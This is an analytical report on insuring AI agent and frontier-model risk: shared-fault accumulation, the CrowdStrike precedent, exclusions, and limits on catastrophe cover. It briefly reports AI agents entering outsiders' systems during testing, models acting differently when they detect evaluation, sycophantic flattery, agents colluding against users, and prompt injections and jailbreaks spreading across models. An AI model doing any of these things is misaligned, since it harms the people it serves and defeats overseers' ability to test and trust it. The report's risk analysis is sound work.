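A database is also less prone to free riding than research is, because its members can refuse access to insurers that contribute nothing. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that a subscription reduces the problem. The larger obstacle, as in cyber insurance, is that insurers want to keep their data to themselves. An established insurer with many claims has more to lose from pooling than a newcomer like AIUC, which has few, so it is unsurprising that AIUC's staff favour the idea.

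Insurers would also have to describe incidents in the same way. In its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asked for a minimum set of categories that institutions in every country could use for both near misses and losses. Institutions would classify the source of a failure, its consequences, how long it took to notice, and which safeguard prevented or limited the loss. The information about safeguards matters most for testing, and cyber insurers' files often lacked it.

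Companies may not report near misses even to a well-designed database, because the reports could damage their reputation or help someone sue them. Trout and colleagues doubt that persuasion will be enough and call for a legal duty to disclose severe incidents. They also suggest a voluntary, anonymous scheme at NIST, modelled on NASA's aviation scheme, that would take reports from both companies and their staff. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of this data will reach only the authorities. An American plan for an AI information-sharing centre for critical infrastructure seems to have stalled, and Trout and colleagues think it would have done little for most companies that use agents.

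The shared database did not exist when Trout and colleagues published in July 2026, and they left the reporting template and its categories for a future paper. Insurers are unlikely to have agreed on a format and begun pooling claims in the few months since. Academic and non-profit databases exist, but they rely on public reports.

### The proposed research institute

The second proposal is an industry body like the one car insurers created for crash tests. It would study failures that spread between agents and develop protections for everyone. Trout and colleagues' examples include firewalls that stop a prompt injection from passing from one company's agent to another's, and circuit breakers that slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading. They also want testing environments where researchers can watch many agents interact before businesses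 connect them for real.

These protections need wide adoption to work. If one company installs a firewall and its suppliers do not, hostile instructions can still spread among the suppliers. Unlike a database, an institute would therefore make its results less useful if it shared them only with paying members.

A team of ten at $300,000 each would cost a modest $3 million a year. It would add a fifth to the number of people who, by Trout and colleagues' estimate, work on failures among many agents. The $3 million is between 1.5 and 15 percent of the assumed premiums for affirmative AI cover, which is a lot for a new market to pay. But most AI risk still falls under older policies, and the insurers that sell those are much larger. Two cents from every $100 of the world's $16 billion in cyber premiums would raise $3.2 million.

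Cyber insurers could therefore pay for such an institute now, but they lack a strong enough reason to. Many have recognised few of their claims as AI claims, and adding an exclusion costs them less than funding research. Like the database, the institute was still a proposal in July 2026, and nothing in Trout and colleagues' account suggests that insurers had committed money to it.

### What governments, developers and philanthropists would still have to fund

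Trout and colleagues write that model developers, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes already put substantial resources into AI safety, and that nearly all of those resources come from outside insurance.

Governments have the best reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, since the public would bear most of the harm. Only they can make companies report incidents. Developers can do work that outsiders cannot, because they have full access to their models and can change the training. They will pay to fix disobedience that customers notice, because a model that disobeys its users is hard to sell. They have less commercial reason to look for problems that would appear only in later, more capable systems, or to publish results that help a competitor.

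That leaves philanthropists and public research funders to support work that has no obvious buyer, especially independent research on misaligned goals and on failures among many agents. Spending on research into failures among many agents is only $15 million a year, so one large donor could double it. Insurers could still pay for parts of this work, such as a test that predicts a loss they cover.

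Insurers may also make safety research more expensive, because commercial testing needs some of the same people. Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, was previously chief operating officer of METR. This is only one example, and he may do more good at AIUC. But if AI insurance grows as its sellers hope, insurers will hire from a small pool of experienced testers, and non-profits will find it harder to match the salaries.

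## Why do losses that strike many customers at once break the market?

Insurers spend little on studying foundation models partly because they try not to pay when one fails. They will insure a company against its own agent's mistakes, but a fault in a popular model could cause the same mistake at thousands of companies on the same day. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and they fear it because insurance depends on most customers not having losses at the same time.

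### The price of a shared fault

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects ten losses a year, or $10 million in claims. If the losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't change the chance of another's, the yearly total will usually be fairly close to that. The insurer might pay $7 million one year and $13 million the next, and it would pay more than about $19 million only once in 250 years. Insurers use rare totals like that last one to decide how much capital they need.

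To survive a year with $19 million in claims, the insurer needs $9 million on top of the $10 million it expects to pay. If investors want a 10 percent annual return for supplying that $9 million, it costs the insurer $900,000 a year, or $900 per customer. The premium is then $10,900, before expenses and profit.

Now suppose that half of each customer's risk comes from a fault in a model they all use. The fault has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring each year and would cost every customer $1 million. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but if the fault occurs, it must pay $1 billion.

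| | Independent losses | Half the risk from a shared fault | Shared fault excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| One-in-250-year total | $19 million | $1 billion | $12 million |
| Extra capital needed | $9 million | $990 million | $7 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital, at 10 percent | $0.9 million | $99 million | $0.7 million |
| Premium per customer | $10,900 | $109,000 | $5,700 |

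Few companies would pay $109,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. With the shared fault, finding more customers would not help, because the cost of capital would stay at $99,000 per customer. If customers' losses were independent, expanding to 10,000 customers would cut the cost of capital from $900 each to about $280. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for the insurance seller AIUC, warn that when extreme losses are large enough, each new policy adds more catastrophe risk than its premium covers.

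The price also depends heavily on an unknown probability. If the shared fault had a 0.3 percent chance instead of 0.5 percent, it would be rarer than one year in 250, so the one-in-250-year total would be about $16 million and the premium about $10,600. The insurer would look safer than one with independent losses, even though it could still lose $1 billion.

The $109,000 premium is a worst case, because a large insurer does not hold separate capital for each kind of risk. A hurricane and a model failure are unlikely to happen in the same year, so the same money can cover both. Sharing capital in this way is partly how insurers cover hurricanes, which also strike thousands of customers at once. Leung and colleagues argue that model failures are harder to insure because a storm has an outside trigger and a measurable strength, while a model fault has neither. Their argument about measurement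 is stronger than the one about triggers, since a customer has no more control over its model provider than over the weather. Insurers can also limit how many houses they cover on one coast, but they can't spread model risk across countries or industries as easily, because companies in all of them use the same few models.

Insurers have no history of AI agent failures that strike many customers at once. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that they can estimate the risk only from similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty software releases.

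### What AI agents have in common

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80 percent of the market for models that businesses build on. They also describe this figure as a share of deployments, which may differ from market share because a few heavy users could account for much of the market. Either way, a flaw at one provider could affect a large part of an insurer's customers.

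A provider can introduce such a flaw through a deliberate change to its model. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. If a similar change reached agents that give financial advice, they might all start approving bad ideas at once. Retiring a model can also cause trouble, because customers then have to move to a replacement with different weaknesses.

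A new model can raise losses even if it works as intended. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released 423 security fixes in April 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Attackers with a similar model could look for the same kind of weakness in software that thousands of insured companies use.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing on which agents run. Google also makes some of the models that agents use. Many agents rely on the same tools, such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other software. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. Security researchers have found most flaws of this kind before criminals could use them widely.

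Almost all models may share some weaknesses. Researchers have shown that certain prompts get past the safeguards of many models, and that a malicious instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next. So far these attacks have only been demonstrated, and none has caused a major loss.

A court ruling can also create losses for many companies at once. If an appeals court ruled that companies must honour whatever their agents promise, thousands of past conversations could become claims, even though the agents were no less reliable than before. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

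Agents could also cause losses by reacting to one another. They might fail to coordinate, work against each other, or cooperate against the interests of the people they serve. People usually compare this to trading programs that sell because others are selling. In a small example from 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again.

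According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same providers and tools. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggests that financial firms and regulators count how many institutions share a model, agent platform or data source, and record how long it takes to detect and reverse an error. An insurer could start more simply by asking each applicant which model its agent uses.

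### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of important systems. The outage is probably the closest precedent for a faulty AI model update, because one supplier's ordinary mistake reached thousands of companies within hours.

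Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from a firm that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The average loss was $44 million, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The average must cover only the affected companies, since $5.4 billion across all 500 would be about $11 million each. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, health care lost the most, $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion.

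Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies had high deductibles and low policy limits. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated worldwide insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024). The low end of CyberCube's range is below Parametrix's, even though Parametrix counted only the Fortune 500, so neither estimate is precise. Both appeared within a week of the outage. About a week later, Gorelick (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

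The insured share of all losses was probably smaller still. The $5.4 billion excludes smaller companies and most foreign ones, and Trout and colleagues estimate American losses at tens of billions of dollars. If those losses were $20 billion, insurers would have covered at most 7.5 percent, even if all the insured losses were American.

Insurers absorbed the losses easily. CyberCube thought the outage might be the largest single loss in the history of cyber insurance, but far smaller than the disasters for which leading insurers hold capital. Even $1.5 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $16 billion that cyber insurers collect in premiums worldwide each year. A failure that hits many customers at once can therefore happen without breaking an insurance market, but insurers avoided serious harm in this case largely because their customers bore most of the cost.

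The outage also showed how hard it is for insurers to know their exposure. Zywave noted that it affected companies that did not use CrowdStrike's software but depended on suppliers that did. An insurer that had asked applicants only about their own software would not have known that these companies were at risk. The law firm Reed Smith pointed out that a single such event can lead to claims under cyber, general liability and directors' policies. An insurer that sells all three might lose more than any one of its departments expects.

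A faulty model update could be worse in one respect. The crashed computers stopped working, so their owners knew immediately that something was wrong, but agents with a faulty model might keep giving customers wrong answers or approving the wrong payments.

### Low limits and upstream exclusions

According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, a co-author of the paper by Trout and colleagues, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. The Decoder reported the number as 1,000 or 10,000 claims. A thousand losses of $400 million would total $400 billion, about 25 times the world's annual cyber insurance premiums.

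Today's AI policies could not produce claims of that size. Even if a thousand customers each had the highest limit on the market, $50 million, they could claim at most $50 billion in total, and most customers have much less cover. Leung and colleagues describe the maximum loss from a provider's failure as unbounded in principle. That is true of the damage as the number of users grows, but the most an insurer could pay is the sum of its policy limits.

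Lower limits help insurers survive shared losses, but they don't reduce the price per dollar of cover. In the earlier example, cutting the limit from $1 million to $100,000 would reduce the worst case to $100 million, which a large insurer can lose in a bad year and still stay in business. The premium would also fall to a tenth, or $10,900. Each customer would still have to find the other $900,000.

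The other response is to exclude shared failures. Chubb, one of the largest insurers, warns in a guide for risk managers that AI may make losses more correlated as companies rely more on outside vendors. According to Tom's Hardware, it has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not events that could cause "widespread" incidents at once. Trout and colleagues recommend an exclusion for upstream model failures, which would apply to outages, fabricated answers and defects in the model itself. This exclusion is narrower than the general AI exclusions that some insurers have adopted, because a customer would still be covered for mistakes in its own product.

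In the example, excluding the shared fault lowers the premium from $109,000 to $5,700. The customer gives up half of its expected claims but pays about 95 percent less. Most customers would accept that trade, so insurers would probably offer it even if none of them wanted to avoid paying claims. The customer still has a 0.5 percent chance each year of an uninsured $1 million loss.

Leung and colleagues found no publicly described product that covers the combined losses many customers would suffer from one provider's failure. They expect insurers to explicitly cap or exclude such losses before anyone creates a special fund to pay for them. Munich Re already limits its exposure under aiSure by capping each performance guarantee. The company also requires regular reports, which could reveal that many guarantees were failing at once.

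### Where did the error begin?

An upstream exclusion is hard to apply. Every agent discussed here runs on a foundation model, so a clause excluding any loss "arising out of" the model might leave almost nothing covered. Bloomberg Law advises policyholders to look for narrower wording, such as exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss, and for wording that requires a closer causal link. An insurer that uses narrower wording has to find out what caused the error.

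Suppose a customer-service agent promises a refund that its owner does not allow. The model may have misread the refund policy, or the owner may have given the agent an out-of-date policy or told it to keep customers happy at almost any cost. The exclusion should apply only to the misreading.

Trout and colleagues propose that investigators run the same prompts on the bare model, without the customer's software, and check the instructions, any data used for extra training, and the documents the agent retrieved. If the bare model gave the wrong refund answer in 2 percent of trials and the customer's full system did so in 20 percent, most of the fault would lie with the customer's system, and the insurer should probably pay. If both were wrong 20 percent of the time, the insurer would have good grounds to refuse.

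The test works only if the investigators know exactly what the agent received and which version of the model it was using. The provider may have changed or withdrawn that version before the claim arrived. The agent may also have read hidden instructions on a web page that has since changed. AIUC wants financial firms to keep records of inputs, outputs, retrieved content, actions and human approvals. It advises them not to rely on a model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what the model did.

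American courts usually require an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so a customer with no logs might have a better chance of being paid than one whose logs suggest the model caused the loss. An insurer can avoid this by making logs a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues accept that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. The insurer might pay a $30,000 refund dispute without one, and the exclusion would then matter only for large losses or for many similar claims at once.

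### One event or three hundred?

Policies often limit what the insurer pays per event and per year. They also contain aggregation clauses, which define when several related losses count as one event. Whether the losses from a faulty model update count as one event or several can change the payment by millions of dollars.

Suppose a software firm's policy has no upstream exclusion, a $100,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each event, and a $5 million limit for the year. A faulty model update causes the firm's agent to make mistakes for a week, and the firm's customers claim $6 million in total.

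| Who claims | Insurer pays if each claim is a separate event | Insurer pays if the update is one event |
|---|---|---|
| 300 customers, $20,000 each | $0, because every claim is below the deductible | $1 million |
| 5 customers, $1.2 million each | $5 million | $1 million |

Grouping claims helps the firm when they are small and the insurer when they are large. Neither can know which kind a fault will produce, so both have a reason to agree on clear wording beforehand.

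Ordinary policy wording was not written for AI failures that hit many customers at once. Clauses that group losses together refer to "related, repeated or continuing acts", and courts often ask whether the losses happened close together in time and place. A faulty update has no location, and the claims might arrive over several years. Such wording has caused disputes before. The owners and insurers of the World Trade Center fought for years over whether the attacks on the two towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries gave different answers for different insurers, depending on the wording each had accepted. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what connects losses, for example by stating whether similar fabrications caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

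The same question arises between insurers and reinsurers. Suppose a reinsurer has promised to pay the part of any event above $50 million, and the update costs an insurer $100,000 on each of 1,000 policies. The reinsurer pays $50 million if the losses count as one event, and nothing if each policy's loss counts as a separate event. An insurer could therefore want to treat the claims as separate events with its customers but as a single event with its reinsurer.

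### Who would pay to prevent the excluded loss?

An insurer that excludes losses from a shared fault saves no money by preventing the fault. If working backup models protected 500 of the 1,000 customers in the earlier example, each of those 500 would avoid an expected loss of $5,000 a year, so none would spend more than that on a backup for this purpose alone.

An insurer that covered the fault would gain far more from the backups. Its expected claims would fall by $2.5 million a year, and its one-in-250-year total would fall from $1 billion to about $500 million, saving roughly $49 million a year in capital costs. It could afford to spend about $100,000 a year on each backup. A large insurer that spread its capital over many kinds of risk would save less. Covering shared failures would therefore give insurers an unusually strong reason to pay for prevention, but the same capital costs make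 the cover too expensive to sell.

Others still have reasons to prevent these failures. A model provider loses customers if its model misbehaves, and it can test and repair the model itself. But it does not bear all the harm. Leung and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to compensate customers for some claims over their models' output, but that these promises are narrow because no provider will accept open-ended liability for what its customers build. The companies that use the model bear much of the remaining harm, and they cannot change how the provider trains the model.

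### Do backup models and quick repairs solve the problem?

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a single provider's failure might do less damage than its market share would suggest. Providers run several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider ready to take over. Trout and colleagues give no figure for "most", but if 80 percent of the 1,000 customers had a working backup, the shared fault would hit only 200, and the premium for full cover would fall from $109,000 to about $26,000. That would still be more than four times the expected loss of $6,000.

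They also point out that developers repair faults quickly and rebuild much of the technology every few months. A hidden flaw therefore has less time to do damage than asbestos, which harmed people for decades before the claims arrived. A model provider can also correct a fault for all its customers at once.

How much these replies help depends on the shared cause:

| Shared cause | Would a backup model help? | Would a quick repair help? |
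|---|---|---|
| Outage at a model provider | Yes, if the backup can handle the extra work | Yes |
| Faulty model update | Only once someone notices the errors | Yes, but it would not undo earlier errors |
| Cloud outage | Only if the backup runs on another cloud | Yes |
| Flaw in a common tool | No | Yes, once customers have installed the repair |
| Weakness common to all models | Very little | Only if someone knows how to repair it |
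| Court ruling | No | No |
| Agents reacting to one another | Perhaps, if the backup behaves differently | Only if someone can slow or stop the agents |

Backups are most useful against outages, which are also the easiest failures to notice. Even then, the backups may lack capacity. If a provider with 40 percent of the market went down and its customers split evenly between two rivals with 20 percent each, both rivals would have to handle twice their usual traffic. The backup might also perform poorly with instructions that the developer wrote and tested for another model.

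The CrowdStrike outage showed that losses can continue after a provider fixes the fault. The company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed needed separate repairs, and some airlines were still cancelling flights days later. Similarly, correcting a faulty AI model would not recover money that agents had already sent to the wrong accounts, and code the model had written could stay in use long after the provider replaced the model.

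Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a serious provider failure caused widespread losses among insured companies without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage comes close to that test for cyber insurance, but low limits and high deductibles kept most of the loss away from insurers, so the outage is weaker evidence about policies large enough to cover most of the damage.

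Insurers could learn something sooner by checking whether customers' backups work. Leung and colleagues say a second provider reduces the risk only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal". They mention failover tests, in which a company switches off its main model to see whether the backup takes over. Such a test might take an hour and would need no access to the model's inner workings. None of the quarterly outside tests in AIUC-1 is specifically a failover test.

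## Who would pay if a frontier developer's model caused a catastrophe?

When insurers exclude failures of the underlying model, a customer that loses money can still try to claim against the company that trained the model. For a very large loss, that company would probably be a frontier developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The leading developers could pay for most accidents out of their own funds, but they have little insurance against larger losses.

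### What the developers have insured

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) quotes brokers who say that AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, but that the companies' growth could push claims past the limits. Some insurers also sell them specialty AI policies. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo told the newspaper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company benefits from a shortage, but the published limits support his claim.

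The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

In the prospectus for its share offering, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and an expert on share offerings told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that long lists are common. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but better evidence that it doesn't have enough insurance to cover one, since a company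 with such cover would presumably have told investors.

Anthropic does not appear to have published its policy limits, but one past claim gives a hint. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who sued over its use of pirated books to train AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the whole amount. A catastrophe could cost a hundred times as much as that settlement.

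Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others with no upper limit. Leung and colleagues describe model providers' promises to their customers as narrow. Both can be true, because a promise may cover only a few kinds of claim without limiting the amount.

OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a 2025 press report. OpenAI said that it had no captive at the time and would not comment on future plans. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for liabilities such as cyber attacks and social media. A captive sets money aside before an accident, which could help victims if the parent company later goes bankrupt. But the money comes from the parent, and one large claim can use it up.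 A captive would also be unlikely to force a developer to do more testing, because the developer would control it.

### How far the developer's own money would go

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The total, about $132 billion, is more than 2,600 times Munich Re's $50 million limit.

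A company this rich could survive a $50 million loss without insurance. The Hindustan Times article suggests another reason to buy a policy: even a small one shows regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. The value of that signal depends on the quality of the assessment. At the cyber premium rates reported by Trout, who works for the insurance seller AIUC, a $50 million policy would bring in at most $250,000 a year, which would not pay for much examination of a frontier model. AI cover may well cost more, but the insurer also has to pay claims and staff out of the premium.

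Victims of a catastrophe could not count on the whole $132 billion. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If its model caused $500 billion of damage and the company went bankrupt, the victims and the cloud companies might share the $132 billion in proportion to what they were owed. The victims would then get about $69 billion, or 14 cents on the dollar. Their share might be higher, because the cloud companies could rent their computers to someone else, which would reduce those companies' claims.

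If Anthropic owed $100 billion after a smaller disaster, it might be able to raise money by selling new shares, as long as investors still believed it had a future. Before the offering, press reports valued it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

In the $500 billion case, other people would bear about $430 billion of the damage. Some of the victims' life, health and property insurers would pay regardless of who caused the harm, unless a policy exclusion applied. Governments would probably pay too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance and set up a public fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. A developer's managers might expect similar treatment and so take less care.

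The developers have kept operating despite the lack of insurance. CSIS argues that many, perhaps most, American businesses are effectively prohibited from doing anything they cannot insure. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might be uninsurable, and its offering still reportedly drew orders for six times as many shares as were available, according to Bloomberg Law.

### A small test of the cover in 2026

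In the summer of 2026, developers including OpenAI disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during testing. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they raised the question of who pays when a developer's agent harms an outsider.

Nobody seems to have published what the incidents cost or whether anyone made an insurance claim. The organisations presumably paid to investigate and repair their systems, at least at first. The developers would have paid for their own investigations and for any delay to their work, which can be expensive. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Insurance for lost income normally pays when an insured event interrupts a business, so a developer that slows down by choice bears the cost itself.

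If an agent entered an organisation's systems, the organisation would probably claim on its own cyber insurance. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes professional firms' commentary, argues that it is far from clear whether existing cyber policies cover losses from an agent's autonomous activity. The organisation seems to have a good case, because software entered its systems without permission. But if its policy requires a malicious act, the insurer could reply that no person meant any harm. An insurer that did pay could usually take over the organisation's legal claim and pursue the developer for the money.

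The developer's own policies fit less well. Its cyber policy mostly covers attacks on its own network, but here its agent was the intruder. A technology E&O insurer might object that the harmed organisation had bought nothing connected with the test, and a general liability insurer could dispute whether there was property damage, as with the deleted database. Any of these insurers might also invoke the usual exclusion for harm that the policyholder intended. The developer would answer that it had ordered a test and had not intended a break-in.

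Cowbell's announced policy would come closer, but it is for small and medium-sized businesses. No comparable policy on sale appears to have a limit high enough to matter to a frontier developer.

No insurer appears to have announced that it changed a developer's terms or demanded a new test because of the incidents. Some may have done so without announcing it, since negotiations over large policies are private. The Mondaq article proposes questions for insurers to ask at renewal, such as whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, what stops an agent from reaching other systems, and whether the company has written rules on AI. All the questions concern governance and access controls, and a company could answer them without testing an agent.

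Underwriters ask for evaluation results and model cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and tests, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the policyholders' lawyer David Halbreich. Frontier developers already produce both, so these requests might not lead to more testing. They could even make developers less open. Halbreich warns that a company's statements about its governance can become warranties, promises whose breach lets the insurer refuse a claim. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Its lawyers would be reluctant to let a policy treat those test results as guarantees.

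### The ceiling on private cover

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and risk models. They expect limited private insurance for catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that.

A company gets a high coverage limit by buying a tower, a stack of policies in which each insurer starts to pay once the policy below reaches its limit. If each insurer supplied $50 million, a $50 billion tower would need 1,000 insurers. The table compares the possible sources of payment with the hypothetical $500 billion catastrophe.

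| Possible source of payment | Amount | Share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors, at its highest limit | $50 million | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | Up to $300 million | 0.06% |
| Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could offer one company | $20 billion | 4% |
| Trout and colleagues' rough ceiling for private cover | $50 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, before other debts | $132 billion | 26% |

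Past disasters suggest that $50 billion is a reasonable ceiling on what insurers would pay. Insurers paid about $32 billion for the September 11 attacks, which is close to $60 billion in today's money. Reinsurers then largely stopped covering terrorism, and Congress responded with a federal programme in 2002. For Covid-19, the broker Howden counted about $44 billion of insured losses by early 2022. The International Monetary Fund expected at the time that the pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, so insurers had covered about 0.3 percent of the projected loss. Many business policies paid only after physical damage, and others excluded viruses.

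In both cases, thousands of policyholders made the claims, and insurers around the world had collected premiums from them for many kinds of risk. A single developer's policy would concentrate a similar loss on the insurers that covered that company.

Trout and colleagues worry most that insurers might suddenly withdraw AI cover after a catastrophe. They think that this, combined with a slowdown caused by the catastrophe, could turn only about $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost economic output. They cite the period after September 11, when the loss of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. The trillions are a worst case, but the mechanism is plausible, because a bank might tolerate uninsured AI agents before a disaster and switch them off afterwards.

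### Could better testing make a catastrophe insurable?

Several separate obstacles keep catastrophic AI harm out of the insurance market, and testing would help with some more than others.

**Too little capital.** Suppose a developer wants $50 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. Expected claims are only $50 million a year, but keeping $50 billion ready costs $5 billion a year at the 10 percent cost of capital used earlier, so the premium is about $5.05 billion. Anthropic, which had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 according to thezvi, could afford this with about 7.5 percent of its annualized revenue, but the cover would be less than half the size of its own cash.

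A test that halved the chance of disaster would lower the premium by $25 million, or half a percent, because the insurers would still need the $50 billion in capital. If they could use the same capital to back ten unrelated risks, they might charge about $550 million, and the test would still lower the premium by less than 5 percent. Testing would be worthwhile, since $25 million a year could pay for a lot of it, but it would not make an unaffordable policy affordable.

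**Damages beyond the developer's assets.** A developer with $132 billion could not pay most of a $500 billion loss, which is the judgment-proof problem on a larger scale. A better test might make insurance for the rest cheaper, but the developer still would not want it.

Nobody has claims data from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and smaller incidents are a poor substitute. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer-reviewed study of incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, found that misinformation dominated the incidents and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits. An underwriter can't use either to estimate how often a model might help someone attack a power grid. If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected yearly claims on a $1 billion policy could be anywhere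 from $100,000 to $10 million.

Testing could help most with this obstacle. If tests show that a model lacks the skill to do a certain kind of damage, an underwriter can set that risk near zero without any history of claims. If the model has the skill, the evidence is weaker, because the insurer has to rely on safeguards, and tests show only that they held against those testers. Experience alone would not be enough, because by the rule of three, showing that a disaster has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would take about 3,000 years of running similar models without one. Insurers would instead have to rely on disaster models, using tests to estimate the chance of each step, as engineers do for nuclear plants. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test would undermine those estimates.

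Past experience is a poor guide to losses from deliberate misuse because criminals choose the weakest point and try again when they fail. If a model's safeguards blocked 99.9 percent of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, criminals who tried 1,000 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Red teaming can help an insurer by measuring how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, but the number of people who will try depends on events outside the model.

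Developers may also escape liability for other people's crimes. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the harm, unless the company should have foreseen the crime. Anthropic would struggle to argue that such crimes were unforeseeable, because it told investors that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons and conduct cyber attacks, according to CBS News. But if courts did excuse developers, liability insurers would have nothing to pay and no reason to want safety tests. Insurers that cover the victims directly would still have a reason to want them.

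**Courts cannot trace or compensate some harms.** If criminals released an engineered disease and no one could find out which model had helped them, no developer or liability insurer would pay. Usage records might identify the model in some of these cases, but testing before release would not. Even when the cause is clear, American courts often reject claims for purely financial losses from people who suffered no injury or property damage. A developer might therefore owe nothing for most of the several trillion dollars lost in the slowdown that Trout and colleagues describe.

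In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. An insurer's expected payment is therefore zero however likely extinction is, so it has no financial reason to charge for the risk or to fund a test that would reduce it. Bloomberg Law says that insurance considerations may largely become irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's investors, writing that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

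### Can insurance against smaller accidents prevent large ones?

Insurers might still reduce catastrophic risk without covering it, because the same weakness can cause a small accident or a large one. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that costs $100 million, and a 0.1 percent chance of a similar one that costs $500 billion. A safeguard that halves both chances reduces expected losses by $5 million a year for the small accident and $250 million for the large one. If the safeguard costs $4 million a year, an insurer that covers only small accidents would gain by paying for it, and the public would get most of the benefit without paying.

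But on these figures, the insurer would not pay for a safeguard costing $20 million a year, even though it would be a bargain for society. A safeguard that worked only against the large accident would be worth nothing to the insurer. Insurance would pay for some useful prevention, but only up to $5 million a year, about 2 percent of what the safeguard is worth to society.

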